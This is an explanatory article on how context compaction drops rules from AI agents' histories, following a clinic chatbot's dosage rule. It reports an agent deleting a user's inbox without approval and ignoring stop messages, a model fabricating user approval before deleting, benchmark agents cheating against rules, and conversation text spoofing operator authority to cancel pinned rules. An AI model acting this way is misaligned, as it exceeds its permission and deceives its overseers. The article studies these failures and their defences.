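Five of the nine rules are house rules, which forbid things that would be normal in another organisation. The other four are safety norms that models often follow without being told.

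| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | House rule | 67 points |
| No email outside the company | House rule | 62 points |
| No status reports by email | House rule | 43 points |
| No purchases above $100 | House rule | 43 points |
| Database work only in the approved region | House rule | 33 points |
| No deleting of production data | Safety norm | 14 points |
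| No reading of secret login keys | Safety norm | 10 points |
| No disclosure of social security numbers | Safety norm | 0 points |
| No switching off of audit logs | Safety norm | 0 points |

### The protected system message

In a separate test with three models, Chen delivered the five house rules through different channels and then compacted the history:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
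|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Memory entry (a note that the application saves and loads again later) | 45 points |
| Tool output, such as a policy document | 33 points |

The zero is partly due to the test's design, because the compaction step left the system message unchanged. The test mainly confirms that the models still obeyed an intact rule when the rest of the history had been replaced by a summary. This is useful to know because many programs protect system messages the same way.

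In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found the same divide by replaying recorded agent sessions through the history-shortening code of two agent toolkits, AutoGen and OpenHands. Rules in a protected system message stayed intact in every replay, however little room the history had. With AutoGen's token limit, rules in ordinary messages survived in 15% of replays at the mildest setting and in none at the others. OpenHands kept all the rules in ordinary messages until the history reached its limit, and then lost or weakened every one.

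The clinic's dosage rule is in the system prompt, so this protection applies to it. But the protection covers only the compacting software, and an older llama.cpp server underneath could still delete the system prompt.

### From 0% to 30%

The main experiment used rules outside the system message and summaries written by a model. These are the results for all nine tasks:

| Model | Violations with no rule | Violations after compaction |
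|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

The differences between models are large but imprecisely measured. Chen ran each task only three times per model and condition, so each percentage in the table's model rows is based on 27 episodes. With so few episodes, a model that scored 0% could have a true rate of about 10%. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek broke rules in 16 episodes after compaction and in 10 when no rule was stated. That difference could be due to chance.

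The overall effect is better supported. In a larger run of 1,080 episodes with five of the models, compaction raised violations by 37 points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

All seven models ran through a hosted service. Only Qwen3.6-27B is an obvious candidate for a desktop computer, and its weights would take about 13.5 GB at 4 bits each, plus memory for the KV cache. The summaries were also deliberately short, so that including the rule left less room for other content.

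A second model judged whether each compacted history still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% when the rule had survived (90 episodes) and 38% when it was missing (315 episodes). These figures come from five models and include runs with hostile text in the history, which can make the loss of a rule more likely. When a simple keyword search was used instead of the judge, across all seven models, the rates were 1% and 43%. The 43% is close to the 47% for models that never received a rule, so a model whose summary omits the rule behaves roughly as if nobody had stated it.

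Losing a rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 tests with hosted models in which a tool for the forbidden action was always available. Truncation had removed or damaged the rule in 20 of them, but no model attempted the forbidden action in any test. The models may have avoided it because the tool descriptions still contained indirect hints about what was allowed. A chatbot answering a dosage question in plain text wouldn't have those hints, because it has no tool descriptions.

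### Why position decides the result

Chen also compared four ways of shortening the same histories:

| Strategy | What the model receives | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Recency truncation | Only the newest messages | 38% |
| Hierarchical summary | A summary built up in layers | 36% |
| Model-written summary | A summary of the older messages | 26% |
| Head and tail | The oldest turn and the newest messages | 0% |

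Recency truncation deletes old text regardless of its content. In ConstraintRot the rule comes near the beginning, so truncation always deletes it. The models still broke fewer than half of the rules, because they would have refused some of the requests anyway.

A summary keeps the rule only if the summarising model includes it. A hierarchical summary typically condenses each part of the history and then condenses the results, so the model has to include the rule at least twice. This may be why hierarchical summaries did hardly better than plain deletion.

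Head-and-tail truncation removes the middle of a history. It scored 0% because the rule was in the oldest turn, which this method keeps word for word. The method does not identify rules, so its success depends on where the benchmark places them. In Santos-Grueiro's replays, AutoGen's head-and-tail setting preserved rules in ordinary messages 43% of the time under the mildest pressure and never under the greatest.

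Rules in real files are more scattered. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 50 sets of instructions for AI agents from public code repositories and cut them to half their length. Keeping the beginning preserved 50% of the safety rules, and keeping the end preserved 58%. Both figures are close to the 50% one would expect from cutting without regard to content.

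The same applies to the programs a clinic might use. LM Studio's `truncateMiddle` is a head-and-tail method, since it keeps the system prompt and the first user message. Ollama uses recency truncation but exempts system messages. If a receptionist types the dosage rule as the first message of a chat, LM Studio's setting keeps it and Ollama eventually drops it. Both can lose a rule typed as the third message.

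### Short summaries and repeated summaries

The less room a summary has, the less likely it is to include the rule. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries with the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words is an extreme limit, since the clinic's rule alone takes up nine of them.

Summaries do tend to be short when the window is small, though. The program in Philippe's Docker post produced a 153-token summary, or roughly 100 words, well within the range Chen tested.

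Asking the summariser to keep the rules doesn't reliably preserve them. Zerhoudi and colleagues told several models to keep every safety rule word for word while halving the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run through the compaction command of the coding tool Claude Code, preserved 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. The researchers truncated overlong summaries before counting, so Sonnet may have included some of the missing rules in the text that was cut.

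Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar result with agents that rebuilt existing software from scratch. The first user message contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access, and the summary instructions included a request to keep constraints. The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The later averages may partly reflect which models compact most often. But each summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone states it again.

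In ConstraintRot, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Salle and colleagues can't link misconduct to lost rules in this way, because their agents started cheating before the first compaction.

### Deletion or length

Compacted histories come from long conversations, so length itself could be causing some of the violations. Gamage saw some prohibitions fade while they were still in view. To separate the two, Chen gave GLM-5.1 three versions of the context:

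| Context | Violations |
|---|---|
| Full history of 5,900 tokens, with the rule | 0% |
| Summary without the rule | 60% |
| Same summary with the rule restored | 0% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the rule was present, so its absence caused the violations. This is stronger evidence than comparing summaries that happened to keep the rule with those that didn't, since those summaries could also have differed in other ways.

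The first row is less conclusive about drift, because it covers one large model at one length and the rules concern actions rather than style or wording. It does rule out length as the cause of GLM's violations here, but drift could still add to the problem for a small model or in a much longer conversation.

### Who writes the summary

In the main experiment each model summarised its own history. Chen then let three models work from one another's summaries, using only the house rules. Each cell is based on 15 episodes:

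| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

In the main experiment, GLM never broke a rule after compaction, because the summaries it worked from kept the rule. With a summary from DeepSeek or Claude, it broke 53% of the rules.

The summariser affects violations more than the acting model does. Averaged over the acting models, violation rates range from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, they range from 29% when Claude acts to 55% when DeepSeek does. But the acting model still makes a considerable difference when DeepSeek writes the summary, so the table supports only a weaker version of Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the acting model.

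Operators also can't assume that a model that summarises well in one program will do so in another. When Chen repeated the test with LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs.

The maker's name isn't much of a guide to how well a model keeps rules in a summary either. In the software-building tests by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. But in Chen's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as Opus, was among the worse summarisers. All of these models are much larger than the 1.5-billion-weight summariser in Philippe's program, and even a large open-weight model often omitted a restriction in *Lost in Context Compaction*.

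A local operator may therefore gain more from a better summariser than from a better chat model. The summariser only has to run occasionally, so it can be slower. The operator can also test it separately by compacting a few long conversations and checking whether the rule is still in the summaries.

### House rules and trained refusals

In the main experiment, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for house rules (52 violations in 105 episodes) and by 6 for safety norms (5 in 84). Nobody has trained a model to follow one company's spending limit, but developers do train models to refuse requests such as disclosing someone's social security number. That training is in the weights, which a summary can't change.

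A test with obviously dangerous requests can therefore give false reassurance. A chatbot might refuse to reveal a patient's records after every compaction and still have lost all of the clinic's own rules.

The clinic's dosage rule is harder to classify. Models are trained to be somewhat cautious about medicine, but telling someone the usual dose of a common painkiller is ordinary helpfulness, and only the clinic's policy forbids it. ConstraintRot has no medical task, but Zerhoudi and colleagues built a related test with 200 scenarios that combine exam questions with official drug warnings. In each, the model must either proceed or refuse. With the full warnings, it chose correctly in 96.5% of cases. After Sonnet summarised them, only 81% of the warnings survived, but the model still chose correctly in 92.5% of cases. Perhaps it had already learned many of the dangers in training. That would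 help with a dangerous drug combination, but not with a rule to send every dosage question to the pharmacist.

The kind of rule also affects whether a summary includes it at all. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of them overall. They dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a summarising model mainly keeps what it needs to continue the task. A coding agent can continue without a rule about which files to leave alone, just as a chatbot can answer a patient without a rule that dosage is off limits.

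### Pinning and its weak point

Chen's version of pinning puts each rule back word for word after every compaction and checks that the new context still contains it. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models in the main experiment and under all four shortening strategies.

This took about 47 tokens, a little over 1% of the clinic's 4,096-token window, and fourteen exchanges still fit. Chen also tried a prompt that marks incoming text as untrusted, a common defence against hostile documents. Violations stayed at 43%, because a warning about other text doesn't restore a missing rule.

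A pinned rule could make a model too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit. The models completed 99% of these requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, complete history. These tests used three models and 84 episodes per condition.

The weak point of pinning is that text in the conversation can falsely claim to come from the operator and declare the pinned rule cancelled. Such text raised violations from 0% to 17% in 60 episodes. Labelling the pinned text as changeable only by the operator reduced violations to 10%, or about four fewer episodes. Chen proposes a separate channel for operator instructions that nothing in the conversation can imitate. The check on every tool call in the Singapore experiment relies on a similar separation.

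To pin rules, the software must also be able to identify them. An operator can mark them by hand, which is easy for a clinic with a dozen rules. For large collections, Zerhoudi and colleagues use a model to classify each line once, then preserve every line it labels as a safety rule. When the text was shortened to half its original length, this method kept all the labelled rules, while the best of the ordinary model-written summaries kept 53%. At a tenth of the original length, the method kept 80% because the rules no longer all fit.

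Such a classifier can miss rules phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". One based on GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of these, but every rule phrased as a command. Asking the same model whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised its recognition of statements to 90%. An operator who relies on automatic pinning is therefore safer writing "do not give dosage advice" than "dosage is a matter for the pharmacist".

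The software must also check that the pinned text fits. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases with varying amounts of policy text and very little space. Without a check, the software called the model with some of the rules missing in 25 cases and gave no warning. Adding a check made it stop in those 25 cases. A clinic that pins its whole staff handbook in a small window is better off with an error message than with rules missing without warning.

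### Small models that break a pinned rule

Chen's 0% result comes from large models that obey a rule whenever they can see it. The small models that local operators use may break a rule even when it is visible. In supplementary tests, Santos-Grueiro gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B seven simulated office tasks, each with a rule against some action. A similar set of runs used six hosted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini.

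| Treatment of the history | Rule intact | Forbidden action, small local models | Forbidden action, hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 29% | 25% | 28% |
| Rolling summary | 29% | 21% | 32% |
| Rule repeated at the end | 100% | 35% | 14% |
| Rule pinned | 100% | 41% | Not tested |

Repeating the rule halved the number of forbidden actions by the hosted models, but preserving it didn't help the small models, and pinning it gave the worst result. Llama 3.1 8B, the clinic's model, attempted the forbidden action in 14 of 28 runs with the rule pinned and in 6 of 28 with truncation.

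These runs don't establish that pinning makes small models less safe. The contexts held only 96 to 512 tokens, far fewer than the clinic's window, so a pinned rule may have displaced information the model needed. The runs also reuse the same seven tasks, and Santos-Grueiro presents them only as a diagnostic. A more elaborate method that also kept every rule intact lowered the small models' rate to 18%, but in all of those remaining cases the model still had the rule in its context.

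Before choosing a compaction method, the clinic could start a fresh conversation with the dosage rule at the top and ask its chatbot the forbidden question. If Llama gives a dose even then, pinning the rule won't solve the problem.

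## The deleted inbox: restrictions that a summary leaves out

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an AI agent had cleared out her email after she told it to wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks in a user's accounts. Yue blamed compaction. Researchers have since rebuilt the task with an open-weight model, and their results make her explanation plausible but don't prove it.

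### Four messages in three minutes

Yue asked the agent to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked what it was doing, then told it three times to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent's own message afterwards mentioned hundreds of emails, some trashed and some archived.

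The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That inbox presumably never filled the context window, so the tests couldn't reveal the problem. A clinic that tests its chatbot only in five-message conversations would miss the problem for the same reason.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue instead of stating it as fact, which seems right, since Yue had some doubts herself. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed one.

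The agent's later reply also doesn't fit her account well. When asked whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it" (quoted by Landymore in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*). But this reply is poor evidence of what the model had in its context while it was deleting emails, because a question about an instruction can put the instruction back in the context, and agents often keep a full transcript on disk even when the model works from a summary.

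Compaction doesn't obviously explain why the stop messages failed, since they were new. One possible reason is that the agent hadn't read them yet. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the program calls the model, runs any tool the model requests, and calls the model again. It accepts the next user message only when the model replies without requesting a tool, so a "stop" message can go unread until a long series of deletions is finished. It isn't clear whether that happened here. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the word "stop" on its own, but Yue's messages all contained other words.

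### The same task with an open-weight model

To test the explanation, *Lost in Context Compaction* gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens. The model could list, read and delete emails, and the software did not require approval for deletions. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to".

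When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. A scripted user then told the model to continue, using one of five phrasings such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, for a total of 100 sessions.

| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
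| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the restriction restated | 13 of 100 |

The restriction survived in five of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 of the 100 sessions. This is a poor result for a prompt that has a section for the user's constraints and preferences. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the model deleted ten.

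The model deleted something in 37% of the sessions where the restriction was missing from the summary (28 of 75) and in 8% of those where it had survived (2 of 25). In most sessions without the restriction, the model deleted nothing, perhaps because the summary still described the job as making suggestions.

These percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions, because five sessions share each summary. The 0% rate before compaction also comes from only 20 separate histories, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

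### Why restating the restriction wasn't enough

For the last row of the table, the researchers added the restriction to the first user message after compaction. The summaries and mailboxes were the same as before, so the fall from 30 to 13 is good evidence that the missing text caused many of the deletions.

The remaining 13 sessions include two kinds of failure. In one, the model itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In the other, it asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

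The user's wording probably contributed. "Don't act until I tell you to" is a ban that the user can lift, so the model has to judge whether the user has lifted it, and the message with the reminder also said to continue. "Keep going" did no harm before compaction, when the original request for suggestions was still in the context. Afterwards, the reminder could appear next to a summary that described the job as deletion.

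Pinning reduced violations to zero in ConstraintRot, but the model made only one tool call there. These sessions could run to 800 turns, and the model could make a mistake at each one. The instruction "Never delete email" would leave the model less to interpret.

### Fifteen restrictions in three kinds of history

One inbox and one instruction can't show how common the problem is, so *Lost in Context Compaction* also reports a larger study. The researchers wrote 15 user instructions about how to work, such as drafting emails without sending them, using metric units, or never writing down the user's phone number. They inserted each into 50 long histories of three kinds: ordinary chats, work with tools, and research on a single question. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens. By default, the instruction came at the end of the first user message, after the words "For the rest of this session".

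GPT-5.4 judged whether each compacted history still contained the instruction. A human labelled 50 examples without seeing the model's verdicts, and all 50 labels matched.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Delete less important words (LLMLingua-2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary by Gemma-4-E4B | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
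| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average is 17%, but it falls to about 6% without the two rows for GPT-5.4-mini, a hosted model that the researchers tested on histories of 220,000 tokens. Keeping only the last five turns fails because the instruction was in the first message.

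The Gemma and Qwen rows matter most for a small deployment because these models need less memory. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B would need about 15 GB and Gemma-4-E4B, one of Google's small models, much less, compared with about 60 GB for gpt-oss-120b. Averaged over the three kinds of history, Gemma kept 6% of the instructions and Qwen 2%. Both used Anthropic's general summarisation prompt, which has no section for constraints.

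When the researchers' summary prompt also told the model to preserve every lasting instruction from the user, the share of instructions that Qwen kept in chats rose from 3.3% to 37.6%. Operators can easily try this, but the summaries still lost more than 60% of the instructions.

Inserted instructions might be easier to overlook than ones that belong to the task, so the researchers also took 126 real constraints from software issue reports, along with the coding sessions in which agents had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping the last five turns preserved 17.5%, a better result than with inserted instructions, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint while working.

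### Small models that missed the rule in the full history

The study also measured behaviour. After each history or summary, a model had to choose between an answer that followed the instruction and one that broke it, so guessing would give about 50%. To correct for what models choose anyway, the researchers define effective retention as

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

where c_comp is compliance with the compacted history, c_none is compliance with a full history that never contained the instruction, and c_restated is compliance when the instruction follows the summary. With Qwen's summaries of tool use, this gives (53.6 − 46.1) / (99.1 − 46.1), or 14%. Even that is flattering. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the instructions and still scored between 3% and 8%, so shortening a history seems to change the answers slightly by itself.

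A further test varied the model that answers, using tool-use histories and summaries by gpt-oss-120b:

| Answering model | Full history, no rule | Full history with rule | Summary | Summary with rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |

For the two smaller models, a rule at the start of a 100,000-token context raised compliance by only about one percentage point, even without compaction. They did better with the summary, although most summaries left out the rule. When the rule came just before the question, they almost always followed it. A short context with the rule near the end may work better for a small model than a long, complete history.

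However, choosing between two prepared answers is easier than doing a real task. The inbox sessions are a reminder that a model can pass this kind of test and still make mistakes during long work.

### Length, position, repetition and wording

Summaries kept far more instructions when the history was short. On the tool-use data, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. The summaries hardly got longer. Qwen's averaged 301 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 349 for a 100,000-token one. A summary of the longer history covers much more material in almost the same space, which leaves less room for a single sentence from the user.

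Position matters too. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt, again on tool-use histories:

| Where the instruction was | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Latest user message | 81% | 80% |

The researchers think that an instruction is more likely to survive if it is close to the request to summarise, which comes right after the history. This fits the finding that halving the history helped the earliest instruction most and the latest hardly at all. However, the paper's main text describes the tool-use data as an exception to this trend, and these figures don't show that, so the effect may vary more between summarisers than the table suggests.

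Repeating an instruction helped up to about ten times, and retention levelled off at around thirty. Wording had a moderate effect. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded instructions in tool-use histories, 22.0% of those that began "This is an important constraint", and 24.1% when the user also said that the instruction applied to the whole session. Qwen never kept more than 2.5%, whatever the wording. Writing "IMPORTANT" in front of a restriction is sensible, but it may make no practical difference on a small machine.

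### Keeping the restrictions in a separate list

Because summarisers preserve restrictions so badly, the researchers used another model to extract them. This model, Qwen3.5-9B with no extra training, reads each user message as it arrives. It also receives the list of restrictions found so far and the assistant's previous message, which helps it interpret phrases like "do that from now on". The researchers prompt it to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, the software adds the instruction to the list. After every compaction, the software places the whole list after the summary.

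| History | Kept by summaries | Kept by the extractor | Compliance with summary | Compliance with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

This is a form of pinning in which software finds the rules itself. It works because the model judges only one short message at a time. The longest test took about 13 seconds for roughly 257 user messages, or a twentieth of a second each, on a powerful workstation graphics card. On a reception computer, the 9-billion-weight extractor would need about 4.5 GB of additional memory at 4 bits per weight. A clinic could use its existing chat model instead, but would have to test how well it does the job.

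The high scores may partly reflect the test material. By default, the inserted instructions began "For the rest of this session", which is the kind of signal the extractor looks for. It is prompted to skip doubtful cases and instructions that belong only to the current task. It could therefore skip Yue's "don't action until I tell you to", and the inbox experiment didn't include the extractor. Restrictions on actions were also the hardest type to preserve, with 88.2% kept on average.

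The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the model opened with a tool. The procedure also never removes entries, so after the user says "go ahead and delete them", the list would still contain the instruction to wait. The application would need some way to remove it.

### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues found that agents mostly don't do badly on long tasks, even though compaction loses so much. They had agents reproduce research papers and train small language models, in addition to the software-building tasks in which summaries lost the rules against cheating. They varied the point of compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, and at the highest, about twice or less.

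Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earliest compaction, but its scores on the software tasks held steady. Results on the model-training tasks varied too much to tell whether compaction had an effect.

In these benchmarks, the goal is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is in files on disk. After a compaction, the agent can reread the code and see what remains to be done. But a ban on internet access isn't recorded in the code, so if the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it. Most of the scoring also ignores how the agent reached its result, so a program copied from the internet can pass the same tests as an original one.

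Salle and colleagues recalculated the scores, giving a zero to every run that broke a rule. The recalculated score was 0.03 below the average for each task in runs without compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions, while the ordinary score stayed nearly flat. However, runs with many compactions are also longer, and there were few violations.

In the real coding sessions, where users add instructions as they go, summaries dropped rules on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped specifications. With a second judging model, the contrast was similar and the overall loss was somewhat higher (24.5% against 19%).

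How much damage these omissions did is less certain. Half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Of those that did, agents violated 29% (7 of 24), compared with 19% of the instructions that the summary had kept (26 of 137). In the software tasks, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. Either difference could be due to chance.

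Models also differed in when they broke rules. Of 12 Claude Opus runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction. The GPT models nearly always broke one after compaction, but their summaries dropped most rules anyway, so the order of events is weak evidence of harm. The inbox experiment is better evidence because it compares the same summaries with and without the restriction restated.

### The clinic's prompt and the staff's instructions

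All of these restrictions came from users. Agent programs usually put the system prompt at the start of every call to the model, as Tirmazi and colleagues describe, so the clinic's dosage rule normally doesn't depend on the summariser.

A restriction that someone adds during a conversation lasts only while it stays in the context window or a summary includes it. Suppose the clinic gives its model access to the reception mailbox, and a receptionist writes "suggest which messages to delete, but don't delete any yet". Yue made the same request on a larger machine. Emails in the experiment averaged about 340 tokens, and the listing tool returned up to 25 at once. A full page would therefore take roughly 8,500 tokens, about twice the clinic's 4,096-token window, so the software would truncate the conversation or return an error before it summarized anything. Ollama, for example, would drop the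 receptionist's older message and keep the newest tool result.

If the tool returned emails one at a time, about ten would fit beside the system prompt. If compaction ran at 3,277 tokens and left a 300-token summary, each cycle would make room for roughly 2,600 new tokens, and the experimental mailbox would need about 60 compactions instead of one. Each compaction would summarize a short history, and summaries do best on short histories. But even if each summary independently had a 90% chance of keeping the restriction, the restriction would have less than an even chance of surviving seven compactions. This calculation is only an illustration, since none of these studies tested windows this small.

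After the accident, Yue's agent wrote that it would save her requirement to its memory as a hard rule. OpenClaw keeps such notes in a file, and according to Tom's Hardware, the file's contents effectively survive compaction. They do so only if the software reloads the file into the context. In ConstraintRot, models broke rules from memory entries far more often after compaction had removed those rules. The application could store the receptionist's "don't delete any yet" outside the conversation and attach it to every model call until the receptionist clicks a button to approve the list. The deletion tool could also check for that click.

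## Training a rule into the weights instead of stating it in the prompt

The remedies so far keep the dosage rule as text, which software has to protect or put back. A clinic that runs its own model could instead train it to refer dosage questions to the pharmacist without an instruction in the prompt. The rule would then take up no tokens, and no truncation or summary could remove it. If the clinic trained its whole system prompt into the model, its 4,096-token window would hold sixteen exchanges instead of fourteen.

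A rule trained into the weights is safer than one in the prompt in that it can't be dropped when the context runs out. But a trained rule is harder to check and change than a written one, and later training can weaken it. Even the refusals that large developers train into their models become unreliable in long contexts.

### Context distillation

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the usual method, context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted the effect of a prompt made up of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, without the prompt taking up space in the context window.

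Training a model directly on the text of a prompt teaches it to predict similar text rather than to act on the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, but training on the list gives a model no particular reason to start with 64.

In context distillation, the model with the prompt is the teacher and the model without it is the student. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to reduce

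L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities and p_θ the student's. D_KL is the KL divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift.

Suppose a patient asks how many tablets to take. With the rule in its prompt, the model has a 90% probability of starting its answer with "Please", as in "please ask the pharmacist", and a 10% probability of starting with "Take". Without the rule, the probabilities are 20% and 80%. The divergence for this word is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 85% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.01. The software makes the same comparison at every token.

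The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many, but not all, of the original tests. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss.

In newer versions, the student writes the practice answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student answers without the prompt and a frozen teacher with the prompt supplies its probabilities for each token, so the student trains on its own mistakes. The method also swaps the two distributions in the divergence, which heavily penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability. This should suit a prohibition, where the main aim is to make certain answers rare.

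### The dosage rule, step by step

The clinic could train the rule into Llama 3.1 8B with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The original weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix W, training produces two much smaller matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. The rank is the number of columns in B. A rank-16 adapter on the four attention matrices in each of the 32 layers has about 13.6 million numbers and takes up 27 MB at 16 bits each. The adapter can be a separate file, so the clinic can remove it later.

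The clinic starts by collecting a few thousand patient questions, but it doesn't need to write the answers. Many questions should ask about doses, including indirectly ("can I double up tonight?"), and many should look similar but be harmless ("how many tablets are in the box?"). Some should come at the end of a long conversation, because the rule has to work there.

A stronger model can write the questions. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, give such a model a written safety policy and ask for requests that would violate it. They then rank each request x by

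s(x) = ℓ(y_S | x) − ℓ(y_T | x)

where y_S is the student's usual answer, y_T is the teacher's answer with the policy in view, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer. A high score means that the policy would change the student's behaviour a lot. Training on the top-ranked requests instead of a random selection raised the share of safe responses on one set of disguised harmful requests from 72% to 84%. The clinic should rank only its dosage questions this way, though. A good rule barely changes the answers to harmless questions, so the ranking would discard most of them.

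Before training, the clinic has to check that the teacher obeys the rule. Llama 3.1 8B attempted the forbidden action in half of Santos-Grueiro's runs with the rule pinned, and a student would learn such lapses too. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a set of instructions turns the teacher's unsafe answer into a safe one. The paper tests three sets on each of three models, with rates between 9% and 78%, and in every model a higher rate led to a less harmful student. The clinic can therefore try several wordings and keep the one that works most often. It can also use a much longer prompt than usual, with sample answers, since patients' conversations won't have to share a window with it.

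During training, one copy of the weights can serve as both teacher and student. It is the teacher when the adapter is off and the rule is in the prompt, and the student when the adapter is on and the rule is removed. The student answers a question, and the software compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token of that answer, then adjusts the adapter. Ye and colleagues ran 50 such steps with 128 questions in each, or 6,400 answers. Accuracy on medical questions was 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% when the teacher changed along with the student. For harmless questions, Fu and colleagues instead give the teacher instructions that encourage a helpful answer.

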